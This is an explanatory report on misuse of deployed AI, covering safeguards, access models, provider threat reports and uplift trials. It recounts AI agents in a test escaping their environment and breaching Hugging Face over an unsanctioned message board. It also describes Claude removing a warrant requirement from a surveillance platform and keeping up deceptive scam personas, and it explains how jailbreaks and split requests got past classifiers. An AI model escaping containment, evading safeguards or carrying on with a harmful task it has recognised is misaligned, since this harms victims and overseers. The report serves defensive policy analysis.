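# Preventing the misuse of deployed AI: how people misuse it, who gets access, and how use is safeguarded

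## What counts as misuse of a deployed AI system, and who can prevent it?

A person misuses an AI system when they use it intending harm or knowingly accepting it. The systems discussed here are mostly general-purpose models, which learn patterns from very large collections of text, images and code and can then write, translate, program or answer questions on almost any subject. A developer deploys a model by making it available to people outside the company through a chat application, a programming interface on which other firms build products, or files that anyone can download. Almost a billion people use such systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries. Some users commit fraud with them, make sexual images of people who never consented, or attack computer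 networks. The review found that cases of fraud and fake intimate images are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, rarer or easier to detect. Developers control many safeguards, but companies that rent out computing power, firms that build apps on someone else's model, customers that give accounts to their staff, and governments each control some that developers cannot.

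### Misuse and its neighbours

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), the first broad treatment of the subject, came out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. It covered any practice intended to compromise the security of people, groups or a society, but not unintended harms such as algorithmic bias. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper and so open them to more people, make some new attacks possible, and make attacks in general more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

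Later definitions still centred on intent. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, exclude accidents and incompetence. They concede that "misuse" is a contentious and political concept because what counts as harmful depends on people's values, so they keep to reasonably clear cases that large parts of society would probably see as harmful. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, add the condition that the user must be acting against the developer's intent. A government that uses facial recognition against a persecuted minority commits misuse under Anderljung and Hazell's definition, but not under DeepMind's if the developer built the system for that purpose. The narrower definition is adequate for a company deciding how to guard its own models, but probably not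 for a legislator.

Intent also covers people who know their actions will cause harm, whether or not they want it to happen. Someone who sells an app that digitally undresses people in photographs is misusing the model behind it, even if they wish no particular victim ill.

Users' honest mistakes and system malfunctions can look like misuse to the victim. An office worker might mistakenly lose the firm's accounts by telling an AI system to clear out an old folder and naming the wrong one. In an example of a malfunction from Shah and colleagues, a system running a power grid causes an outage by overloading a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Nobody meant harm in either case, and ordinary testing and safety engineering are the natural remedies.

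A system can also do damage on its own initiative. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, with certain safeguards switched off. The models were running as agents, which carry out tasks by operating software themselves. They got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident called the actions an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and a contractor, describes agents that coordinated the hack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, dates the intrusion to 11–13 July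 and reports that the losses included four private code repositories.

The same intrusion would have been misuse if a criminal had ordered it, but no person did. The case also falls outside deployment, because the models were being tested and one of them was for internal use only.

Shah and colleagues classify this kind of harm as misalignment, in which the system knowingly, in a broad sense of the word, acts against its developer's intent. They separate it from misuse because the adversary differs and so do many of the remedies. The developer tries to keep dangerous abilities away from hostile people, but it has to change or contain a misaligned system. The two categories overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person and some defences work against both. For instance, OpenAI claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face activity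 as unsafe.

### The chain of a misuse incident

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which an actor acquires the capabilities he needs, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. To see who can intervene, it helps to divide the part up to the harm into smaller steps. A person intends to misuse a model, gets access to it, gets useful help from it, acts in the world, and causes harm.

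In spear phishing, for example, a fraudster writes to a chosen victim while posing as someone the victim trusts. The fraudster wants money from a company (intent). He opens an account with an AI provider, the business that runs a model and serves it to users (access). The model drafts a convincing message in the style of the finance director (help). He sends it to a clerk (action), who pays (harm). A safeguard at any of these points can stop the fraud, and different parties control different safeguards.

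| Link | Safeguards that act there | Who controls them |
|---|---|---|
| Person with intent | Criminal penalties; the prospect that investigators will trace the act | State, with records from the provider |
| Access to a model | Keeping the model on company servers; identity checks; limits on the number of requests; closing accounts | Developer, cloud host, app builder; a customer for its own staff; the state through rules on who may buy what |
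| Useful help | Removing dangerous material from training data; training the model to refuse; filtering requests and answers | Developer and provider; app builder, by narrowing what the app does |
| Action in the world | Screening orders for synthetic DNA or dangerous chemicals; checks on social media accounts | Suppliers and platforms, often under state rules |
| Harm | Spam filters, software patches, removal of abusive images, refunds | Platforms, banks and likely victims; courts for compensation and punishment |

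An AI provider sees the third link well but hardly sees the fourth. It receives a request for a polite, urgent email about an invoice, which could just as easily come from a real finance director. The clerk's email service sees the fourth link instead, so it can compare the sender's address with the clerk's contacts, whether or not a machine wrote the text. Anderljung and Hazell therefore suspect that the best defences against spear phishing are near the end of the chain.

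The case for intervening early is stronger for chemical weapons. In 2021 researchers showed that a model built for drug discovery could generate a list of over 40,000 toxic molecules, some with a predicted lethality above that of the nerve agent VX. To use one as a weapon, someone would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance and spread it, and Anderljung and Hazell think controls on those steps probably matter more than controls on the model. But little can be done to limit the harm once a toxin is in the air, so they also favour intervening early in the chain of misuse.

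App builders have a smaller role in preventing misuse. They can limit what their apps do, and a narrow app is of little use to a fraudster. When OpenAI first offered its GPT-3 model in 2020, outside firms needed approval for the applications they built on it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) notes that OpenAI's guidance suggested a chatbot confined to mathematics would be acceptable but an open-ended one would not.

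### Hosted and open-weight models

Much of the table depends on where the model runs and who has its weights, the numbers set during training that the model uses to turn an input into an answer. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of arrangements between these two, including interfaces that let customers retrain a hosted model for their own purposes without holding a copy.

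Shevlane set out the theory behind the hosted arrangement, which he called structured access and compared to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. The provider of a hosted service can apply both, and can change the rules after deployment if an ability proves dangerous. The provider can also give verified users abilities that it withholds from the public, which is known as trusted access.

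Selective publication is a poor way to prevent harmful uses of a model while allowing harmless ones. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not run it at all or found substitute code online and could use it for anything, harmful or harmless.

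Once a developer publishes weights, it can no longer control the second and third links of the chain for anyone who runs a private copy. It cannot see the requests, close an account or recall the files. Safeguards trained into the model remain in each copy, but users can train them out. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview from the period of GPT-4, cites a study in which researchers reversed the safety training of several of Meta's open-weight Llama models for under $200. A company can still host an open-weight model and filter what its own customers do with it, but the filter does not apply to people who download the model.

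Still, there are good reasons to publish weights. Bengio and colleagues say that doing so lets researchers inspect the model, and that it helps organisations that could not afford to train one, speakers of languages that large companies neglect, and users who want to keep sensitive data on their own devices.

Another objection to structured access is that it concentrates power by letting a few companies decide who gets what. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that giving everyone a copy leaves each person free to use the technology but with no say over how others use it. He adds that wide availability often favours those who already have power, since an employee cannot use workplace surveillance software on the boss. These are fair points against the assumption that open release equalises power. They are less reassuring about a company that sets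 its own access rules with no outside check, and Shevlane's answer depends on institutions that he describes only as possibilities.

### Dual use, and why safeguards come in layers

Dual use makes it hard to build models that cannot do harm, because the same knowledge or help serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A system that searches software for weaknesses helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Brundage and colleagues compared AI in this respect to human intelligence. Shevlane observed that someone can also modify a system designed only for beneficial purposes so that it serves harmful ones.

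Because of dual use, a safeguard often has to allow or refuse a request without the context that would show whether it is misuse. A question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from a security consultant the network's owner hired. Any rule for such questions will let some attackers through and turn some consultants away.

Individual safeguards also fail against people who work at defeating them. OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4's safety and, by Clifford's account, cut rule-breaking responses by 82%. Users still found a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold) within 24 hours of release. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to late 2025, report that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to but still at a relatively high rate, and that rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps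 is sometimes enough.

Engineers therefore combine several imperfect measures, a practice they call defence in depth. If two filters each miss one attack in ten and their failures are independent, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. Real failures tend to coincide, however, because a disguise that gets past one filter often gets past a similar one, and attackers look for such disguises. Layers help most when they rely on different evidence, such as the content of the request, the identity of the user, the account's recent activity, and whether a laboratory supplier recognises the buyer. OpenAI similarly concluded from the Hugging Face intrusion that security controls must be independent of one another.

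In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues combine protecting the weights against theft, training the model to refuse, monitoring use, restricting risky abilities to vetted users, and helping society strengthen its own defences, for example by repairing vulnerable infrastructure faster. They would apply these measures only where tests show that a model has dangerous capabilities, and their paper covers only risks of significant harm to humanity. Most fraud and image abuse is far less severe, so the plan can't be used to decide how much protection those victims should get.

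### What prevention costs legitimate users

Every added layer also catches some people who meant no harm. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose a way to weigh it. Their Value Ratio compares the total harm of the misuses with the total value of the legitimate uses. Their Targetedness Ratio compares how hard a measure hits each. (The paper's verbal definition of the second ratio has the fraction upside down; the equation has it the right way up.) Multiplied out, the two give:

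**harm prevented ÷ benefit lost = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)**

A measure with a result above one prevents more harm than it destroys value, before counting the cost of running it. Suppose that one request in about 10,000 is a misuse, and that a filter blocks 90% of misuses and 1% of legitimate requests. For every 10,000 legitimate requests, it blocks 100 of them and stops an average of 0.9 misuses. If a block removes the whole harm or the whole value of a request, the filter does more good than harm only when an average misuse does more than about 111 times as much harm as an average legitimate request does good. Help with building a mass-casualty weapon far exceeds that threshold, but a mildly deceptive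 advertisement does not. These figures are invented. Realistic ones are scarce, and Anderljung and Hazell list empirical estimates of the trade-off among the research still to be done.

They generally prefer safeguards late in the chain, because whoever acts there knows more about what the person has done. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of the paper, give the example of a ban on all text about violence, which would stop some harmful content along with a good deal of fiction. Restricting a capability becomes justified, in their view, when some or all of these conditions hold:

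- The harm from misuse is especially large, either in absolute terms or in comparison with the benefit of use. An application built to undress people in photographs has so little legitimate value that nobody need regret its loss.
- Measures later in the chain do not work well enough alone. Their comparison is with nuclear weapons, where states limit access because defence is so difficult.
- A targeted restriction is available. A provider might leave single ambiguous requests alone, for example, and investigate accounts that produce suspect material again and again.

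The hardest term in the formula to estimate is probably the effect of catching a misuse. A refusal prevents harm only to the extent that the attacker can't get equivalent help elsewhere. That depends on uplift, the ability a model adds beyond what a search engine, a textbook or another model already offers. If attackers can download a comparable open-weight model, a strict filter on a hosted one may burden legitimate users just as much while preventing much less harm.

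## How have people misused deployed AI so far?

Most of what the public knows about misuse comes from the companies that run the models. These companies ban an account, reconstruct what its holder was doing, and later publish a selection of cases in a threat report. One of the fullest is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from military espionage to a network of deceptive dating apps. Anthropic gives most of the groups behind these operations a number with the prefix GTG, for "generative threat group".

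Cases of misuse can be sorted by how people reached the model and by what it did for them. How they reached it determines which safeguards could have stopped them. Whether the model gave advice, built tools or carried out an attack shows roughly how much human skill and labour it replaced.

### Routes to the model

The simplest way to misuse a deployed model is through an ordinary account. One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used the model to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. At the subscriber's request, Claude removed a warrant requirement from the part that compiles a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the platform because it runs on local machines with a local model.

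Other people hide who or where they are. Anthropic does not offer its models in some countries, and users there disguise their location or buy access from resellers, who open accounts under invented names and forward their customers' requests. One such service had more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic accuses Chinese AI companies of using similar networks for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the largest of these distillation campaigns used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

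A third route is theft. Businesses connect their software to a model with an API key, a string of characters the provider uses to identify whom to bill. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the owner's expense. Anthropic says a thief can also resell the key, and that the activity appears under the owner's name. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. Some sellers of access also cheat their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, but sent buyers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic credentials.

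Insiders hardly appear in the published cases. The closest case involves a Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, that wanted the kind of access only insiders have. It broke into an AI vendor's testing environment and stole the vendor's keys to several providers' models. It then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, trying unsuccessfully to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The lack of true insider cases is weak evidence that there are none, because employees with legitimate access are hard to spot and employers have little reason to publicise such misuse.

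People discover misuse of downloaded weights mainly when they investigate what happened to the victims. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* gives an example from Google's threat analysts. A China-linked group that Google calls UNC6508 ran a local model on hijacked cloud machines during a campaign against US medical facilities.

### The model as adviser

When people use AI as an adviser, it answers questions, plans or drafts, and they do the rest. This kind of help can be hard to judge, as it is in biology.

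A customer of the relay with a dozen users had Claude Opus 5 write a grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour. The subject was orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The applicant proposed to identify genes that the virus uses to disable part of its host's immune response, and to confirm that removing one of them weakens the virus. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. Anthropic's classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers for forbidden content, did not intervene because the stated aim was a weaker virus. But Anthropic notes that knowing what such a gene does is just as useful to someone who wants to preserve or enhance its effect.

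Anthropic withholds the names and countries of the scientists in its five biology cases and does not claim that they intended harm, so the grant application may not be misuse. Anthropic could establish only that the applicant had reached Claude through a covert channel. That is suspicious, but a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve might use the same channel for innocent work. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

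In another of the five cases, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked the subject, so the researcher could discuss the experiments only with its weakest models. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mainly clerical help.

### The model as builder of tools

A model can also write software that people then use themselves. The clearest example among the conventional weapons cases is GTG-87001, a cell in northern Yemen that had programmes for a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for delegating programming work to a model, in place of human software engineers. The cell ran several copies at once, with one writing guidance software, another doing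 research and a third reviewing the code.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. The members concealed what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but the cell had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline and so remained usable after the ban, as did the tools in the Mali case.

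Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested how well models could write software that steers a simulated drone towards a vehicle. Claude Opus 5's software hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches, but only 20% of 540 launches across all nine settings were hits. Software from Kimi K3, an open-weight model, hit on 1.6% of launches overall. No model's software consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys. Because the tests were simulations, they don't show how the same software would perform on real hardware. The results make it plausible that the Yemeni cell got useful engineering help from the model, but not that the model could have given it a reliable weapon.

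### The model as operator

When used as an operator, the model carries out the steps of an attack itself. The precursor to such attacks was GTG-1002, a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the group behind it compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group had built software around Claude Code that let the model explore networks, break in, spread and extract data, and choose its next steps and what to collect as it went. According to Anthropic, by September 2026 every class of attacker it investigated was using models this way, and some of the supporting software was free to download.

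A group known as GTG-20006 used AI for espionage. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking operation. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

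AI assisted at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group also had agents test its malware against security products and rework it until the products no longer recognised it. This reverses an advantage of defenders, who could once slow an attacker for a while by learning to recognise its tools. A human still chose the targets, and otherwise stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

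Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays, worked faster and less selectively. In several intrusions, they stole the victim's API keys for AI models. They used one of these keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, while the key's owner was billed for the usage. They took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider and put it on a public website to pressure the provider into paying a ransom.

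In another intrusion, an affiliate broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate later collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. One attacker claimed to have received rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies it was extorting.

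Anthropic reports that people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it found, so more AI autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm. Autonomy mainly lets attackers use fewer resources per attack, which makes it worthwhile to attack targets they would previously have ignored.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases cannot show whether the operator role is becoming more common. Guru and colleagues tried to measure this with 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify under MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, so the sample was not random. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

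Most of the account holders used Claude to prepare attacks. Far fewer used it to work inside a network they had already entered.

| What people used the model for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware and other attack capabilities | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from compromised computers | 55.9% |
| Weakening the victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to others in the same network | 6.5% |

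Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, calculated by adding ratings for the threat posed by the person, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or possible impact. Security analysts usually multiply such factors, but then a zero for any factor makes the whole score zero. Somebody who had built working malware with clear intent would score zero until there was a victim. Adding avoids this problem, but the score then measures how worrying a case looks rather than how likely the attack is to succeed. Even a user with no ill intent who accidentally comes across dangerous code can score highly.

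The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues also saw requests shift from building attack tools and phishing toward exploring victims' accounts and automating the removal of data, which suggests that more of these people were already inside a network.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. A plausible improvement could account for all of it. Suppose that equal numbers of low-risk and higher-risk misusers were active throughout the year, and that Anthropic always caught 40% of the low-risk ones. If it caught 20% of the higher-risk ones at first and 51% later, their share of the bans would rise from 33% to 56% without anyone changing their behaviour. The change in requests suggests a real shift, but better detection of live attacks would also affect those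 figures. Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of people using AI for attacks is growing, but a rising share among selected accounts doesn't show that.

The highest-risk account holders differed from the rest in what they asked the model to do. The 54 account holders who used it to move through a network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted a high score as well. Stealing login credentials from a compromised machine and planting hidden access on a web server were also much more common in the highest-risk group. Some of this association may arise because the scoring gives heavy weight to these same activities.

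Traditional signs of a serious attacker were poor predictors of risk. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), as did the number of techniques a person used (r = 0.27). Four-fifths of the account holders misused Claude Code, but they scored no higher than those who used the chat application or the programming interface. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts used. It stood out because its software let the model link those techniques together on its own, a capability for which ATT&CK has no category.

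### Fraud and sexual images

Much misuse requires no espionage skills or dangerous new capability. A China-based app studio, GTG-15001, ran more than 20 dating apps where users were supposedly meeting only real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most about 94 per person. Once users had used up their allowance, they had to buy coins to keep matching and chatting.

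The studio also hired real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make the video calls that Claude could not. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception. In a few cases Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for example after a user disclosed a serious illness, but it kept replying in character.

OpenAI has found similar schemes on ChatGPT. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes the company's action in August 2026 against criminals in Poipet, Cambodia, who ran romance, fake investment and bogus police scams. Earlier cases included fake legal services, and Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reports that the fraudsters used long-standing tactics. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had similarly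 described another scam network, apparently also in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing work more efficient and free of errors. Such help may be enough for fraudsters who write to victims in a foreign language.

Making sexualised images of real people takes even less effort. Around January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, had it alter photographs of women, and in some cases of children, to undress them or put them in revealing clothing. They needed only an ordinary account and a short request. The company first limited the image feature on X to paying subscribers. After regulators in several countries objected, it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Grok had posted many of the pictures in public replies, so victims and journalists could see the misuse. Totals for the number of images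 are estimates that depend on what counts as sexualised and which posts someone samples.

### How the OpenAI and Google reports compare

OpenAI's latest report, from October 2026, covers covert influence campaigns, the main one a Russian campaign aimed at Latin America. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a front organisation whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operatives claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Polish news story about one event led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on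 Bandera's admirers.

The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated propaganda was a minor part of their work. Yet OpenAI rated the campaign's impact at the second-highest level on the scale it uses, the highest rating it has given so far. By contrast, Anthropic's report describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 invented news sites, with little visible engagement from real readers. Anthropic placed that operation in the second-lowest of six categories. In these two cases, at least, reach came from deceiving teachers and journalists, and the volume of machine-written text contributed little.

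Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series of reports, draws partly on the work of Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins for the victims. Google's analysts can therefore see attacks that involved other companies' models or none at all. They too describe attackers moving from asking AI for advice to using it to carry out attacks. In one campaign, a criminal used AI agents on a victim's cloud machines to plan, build and carry out the theft of thousands of login credentials in under six hours. But Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026), an account of the September edition, notes that people remain involved in the attacks and that many of the AI techniques are still being tried out.

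In May 2026 Google identified for the first time an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google's discovery may have prevented this. The case seems to be an exception so far. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, which covers the November edition of Google's report, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says that attackers still mostly exploit known weaknesses that nobody has fixed, but much faster and at greater scale. Anthropic likewise found that none of its cyber cases depended on an entirely new technique. Their agreement carries some weight because Google can check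 its view against evidence from victims' systems.

Anthropic writes a lot about agents that break into networks, while OpenAI's recent reports focus more on fraud and influence campaigns. This difference could reflect what people use each product for, or what each company looks for. OpenAI also stresses that misuse seldom stays on one platform. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes people who combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts and use different models for different parts of the work. Each provider may therefore see only part of an operation.

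### Limits of the evidence

Threat reports contain only the misuse that someone detected. Activity on a stolen API key looks at first like the owner's, and providers receive no data from models run on private machines. Some customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers, and one reseller that served virologists used such a service to hide the virologists' requests. Anthropic reports that only one of its cases, a distillation case, involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Effective safeguards could explain this, but so could restricted access or a failure to detect misuse.

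The reports are also little help in estimating how often people misuse AI. Anthropic says it picked notable and novel cases, which are not typical misuse. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many accounts the company examined, how it chose them and how much misuse it missed. A company may ban more accounts because misuse has grown or because it has hired more investigators. Hultquist told ITPro that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", but he offered this as a reasonable assumption, not a count.

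Even the details of a known case can be unreliable. The Russian operatives in OpenAI's report asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America that they could take credit for, and OpenAI could not corroborate all of their claims. Providers also have their own interests. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that only vetted users should have access to the most powerful biological capabilities, which may well be right, but Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish. Independent investigators can correct for this when they have evidence from outside the company. For instance, a research group that tracks the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner tipped Anthropic off about an influence operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was behind it.

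It is harder still to know what would have happened without AI. Criminals searched the internet for exposed passwords and extorted companies long before they had language models. Anthropic believes that several of the campaigns it stopped would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Its investigators based this judgement on the work they saw, but they had no similar group of attackers without AI for comparison. A refusal also does not necessarily end a project. When Claude blocked the virologists' requests, the reseller's developer changed the service to send such requests to more permissive models.

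## How much does AI add to what an attacker could already do?

Uplift is the ability to cause harm that a model adds to a person's other tools. It depends on what those tools are, so researchers choose different baselines. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, compared people who used a model with people who had an ordinary search engine. This comparison shows how much AI changes what people can do. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the release of a model called Beam, describes a comparison with the open-weight model Kimi K3. Comparing against an open-weight model shows how much one more release adds, which is closer to what a developer has to decide.

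However, if every developer compares its model only with the latest open-weight model, small increases in an attacker's chance of success can add up to a large one. If five successive models each raise that chance by 20% over the model before, no single release looks alarming, but the fifth leaves the attacker with about two and a half times the original chance.

### From uplift to expected harm

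A simple formula connects uplift to the damage people suffer:

**expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm of a success**

AI can raise all three terms. The number of attempts grows when people who lacked the skill can now try, and when existing attackers can work faster or against more targets, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did. The chance of success rises when a model corrects an attacker's mistakes or fills gaps in their knowledge. Working faster can also raise it, because defenders have less time to react. Severity rises if the model helps someone make a more destructive weapon or find more valuable data to steal.

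The following figures are invented. They start from 1,000 attempts a year and assume that each success does $10 million of damage.

| Case | Attempts | Chance of success | Successes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | $10 million |
| AI makes each attempt more likely to succeed | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 | $30 million |
| AI also doubles the number of attempts | 2,000 | 0.3% | 6 | $60 million |
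| The same, but the 1,000 newcomers succeed only 0.1% of the time | 2,000 | 0.2% on average | 4 | $40 million |

In the third case, two moderate changes produce a sixfold increase because the terms multiply. The terms also aren't independent, as the last case illustrates. People who try for the first time because of AI are probably less capable than those who were already trying, so they may lower the average success rate even as they add to the total harm.

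Experiments on uplift mostly study an attacker's chance of success, and usually only some of the factors that affect it. They provide little evidence about how many people would attempt an attack, which depends on motives and the fear of being caught.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work with potential for misuse. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

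The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus. They received no guidance, protocols or instructions on which materials to choose. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. The first rate is 0.79 times the second, but with so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half.

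Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other measurements lean towards a modest benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the procedures. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

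The participants' chat records help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often proposed wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, and a novice may not recognise a wrong answer. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some manual techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

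These results are a weak guide to current models. The trial ended in August 2025, and GPT-5 became available to participants only partway through. If wrong sequences were a major obstacle, a more accurate model could remove it without users becoming more skilled. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems had already reduced such errors before the study was published. They warn against treating their estimate as the worst case for frontier models.

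The trial also does not show how much a model helps experts. They can spot bad answers and ask better follow-up questions, so they might gain more than novices from the same model, although they also need less help. A team with most of the necessary skills may only need to fill gaps in its knowledge, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighbouring disciplines could use AI to do this.

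Other design choices affect how far the trial applies to real attackers. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without that protection. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. A novice who completed every task would still be some way from being able to make a weapon alone.

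### Larger effects on paper

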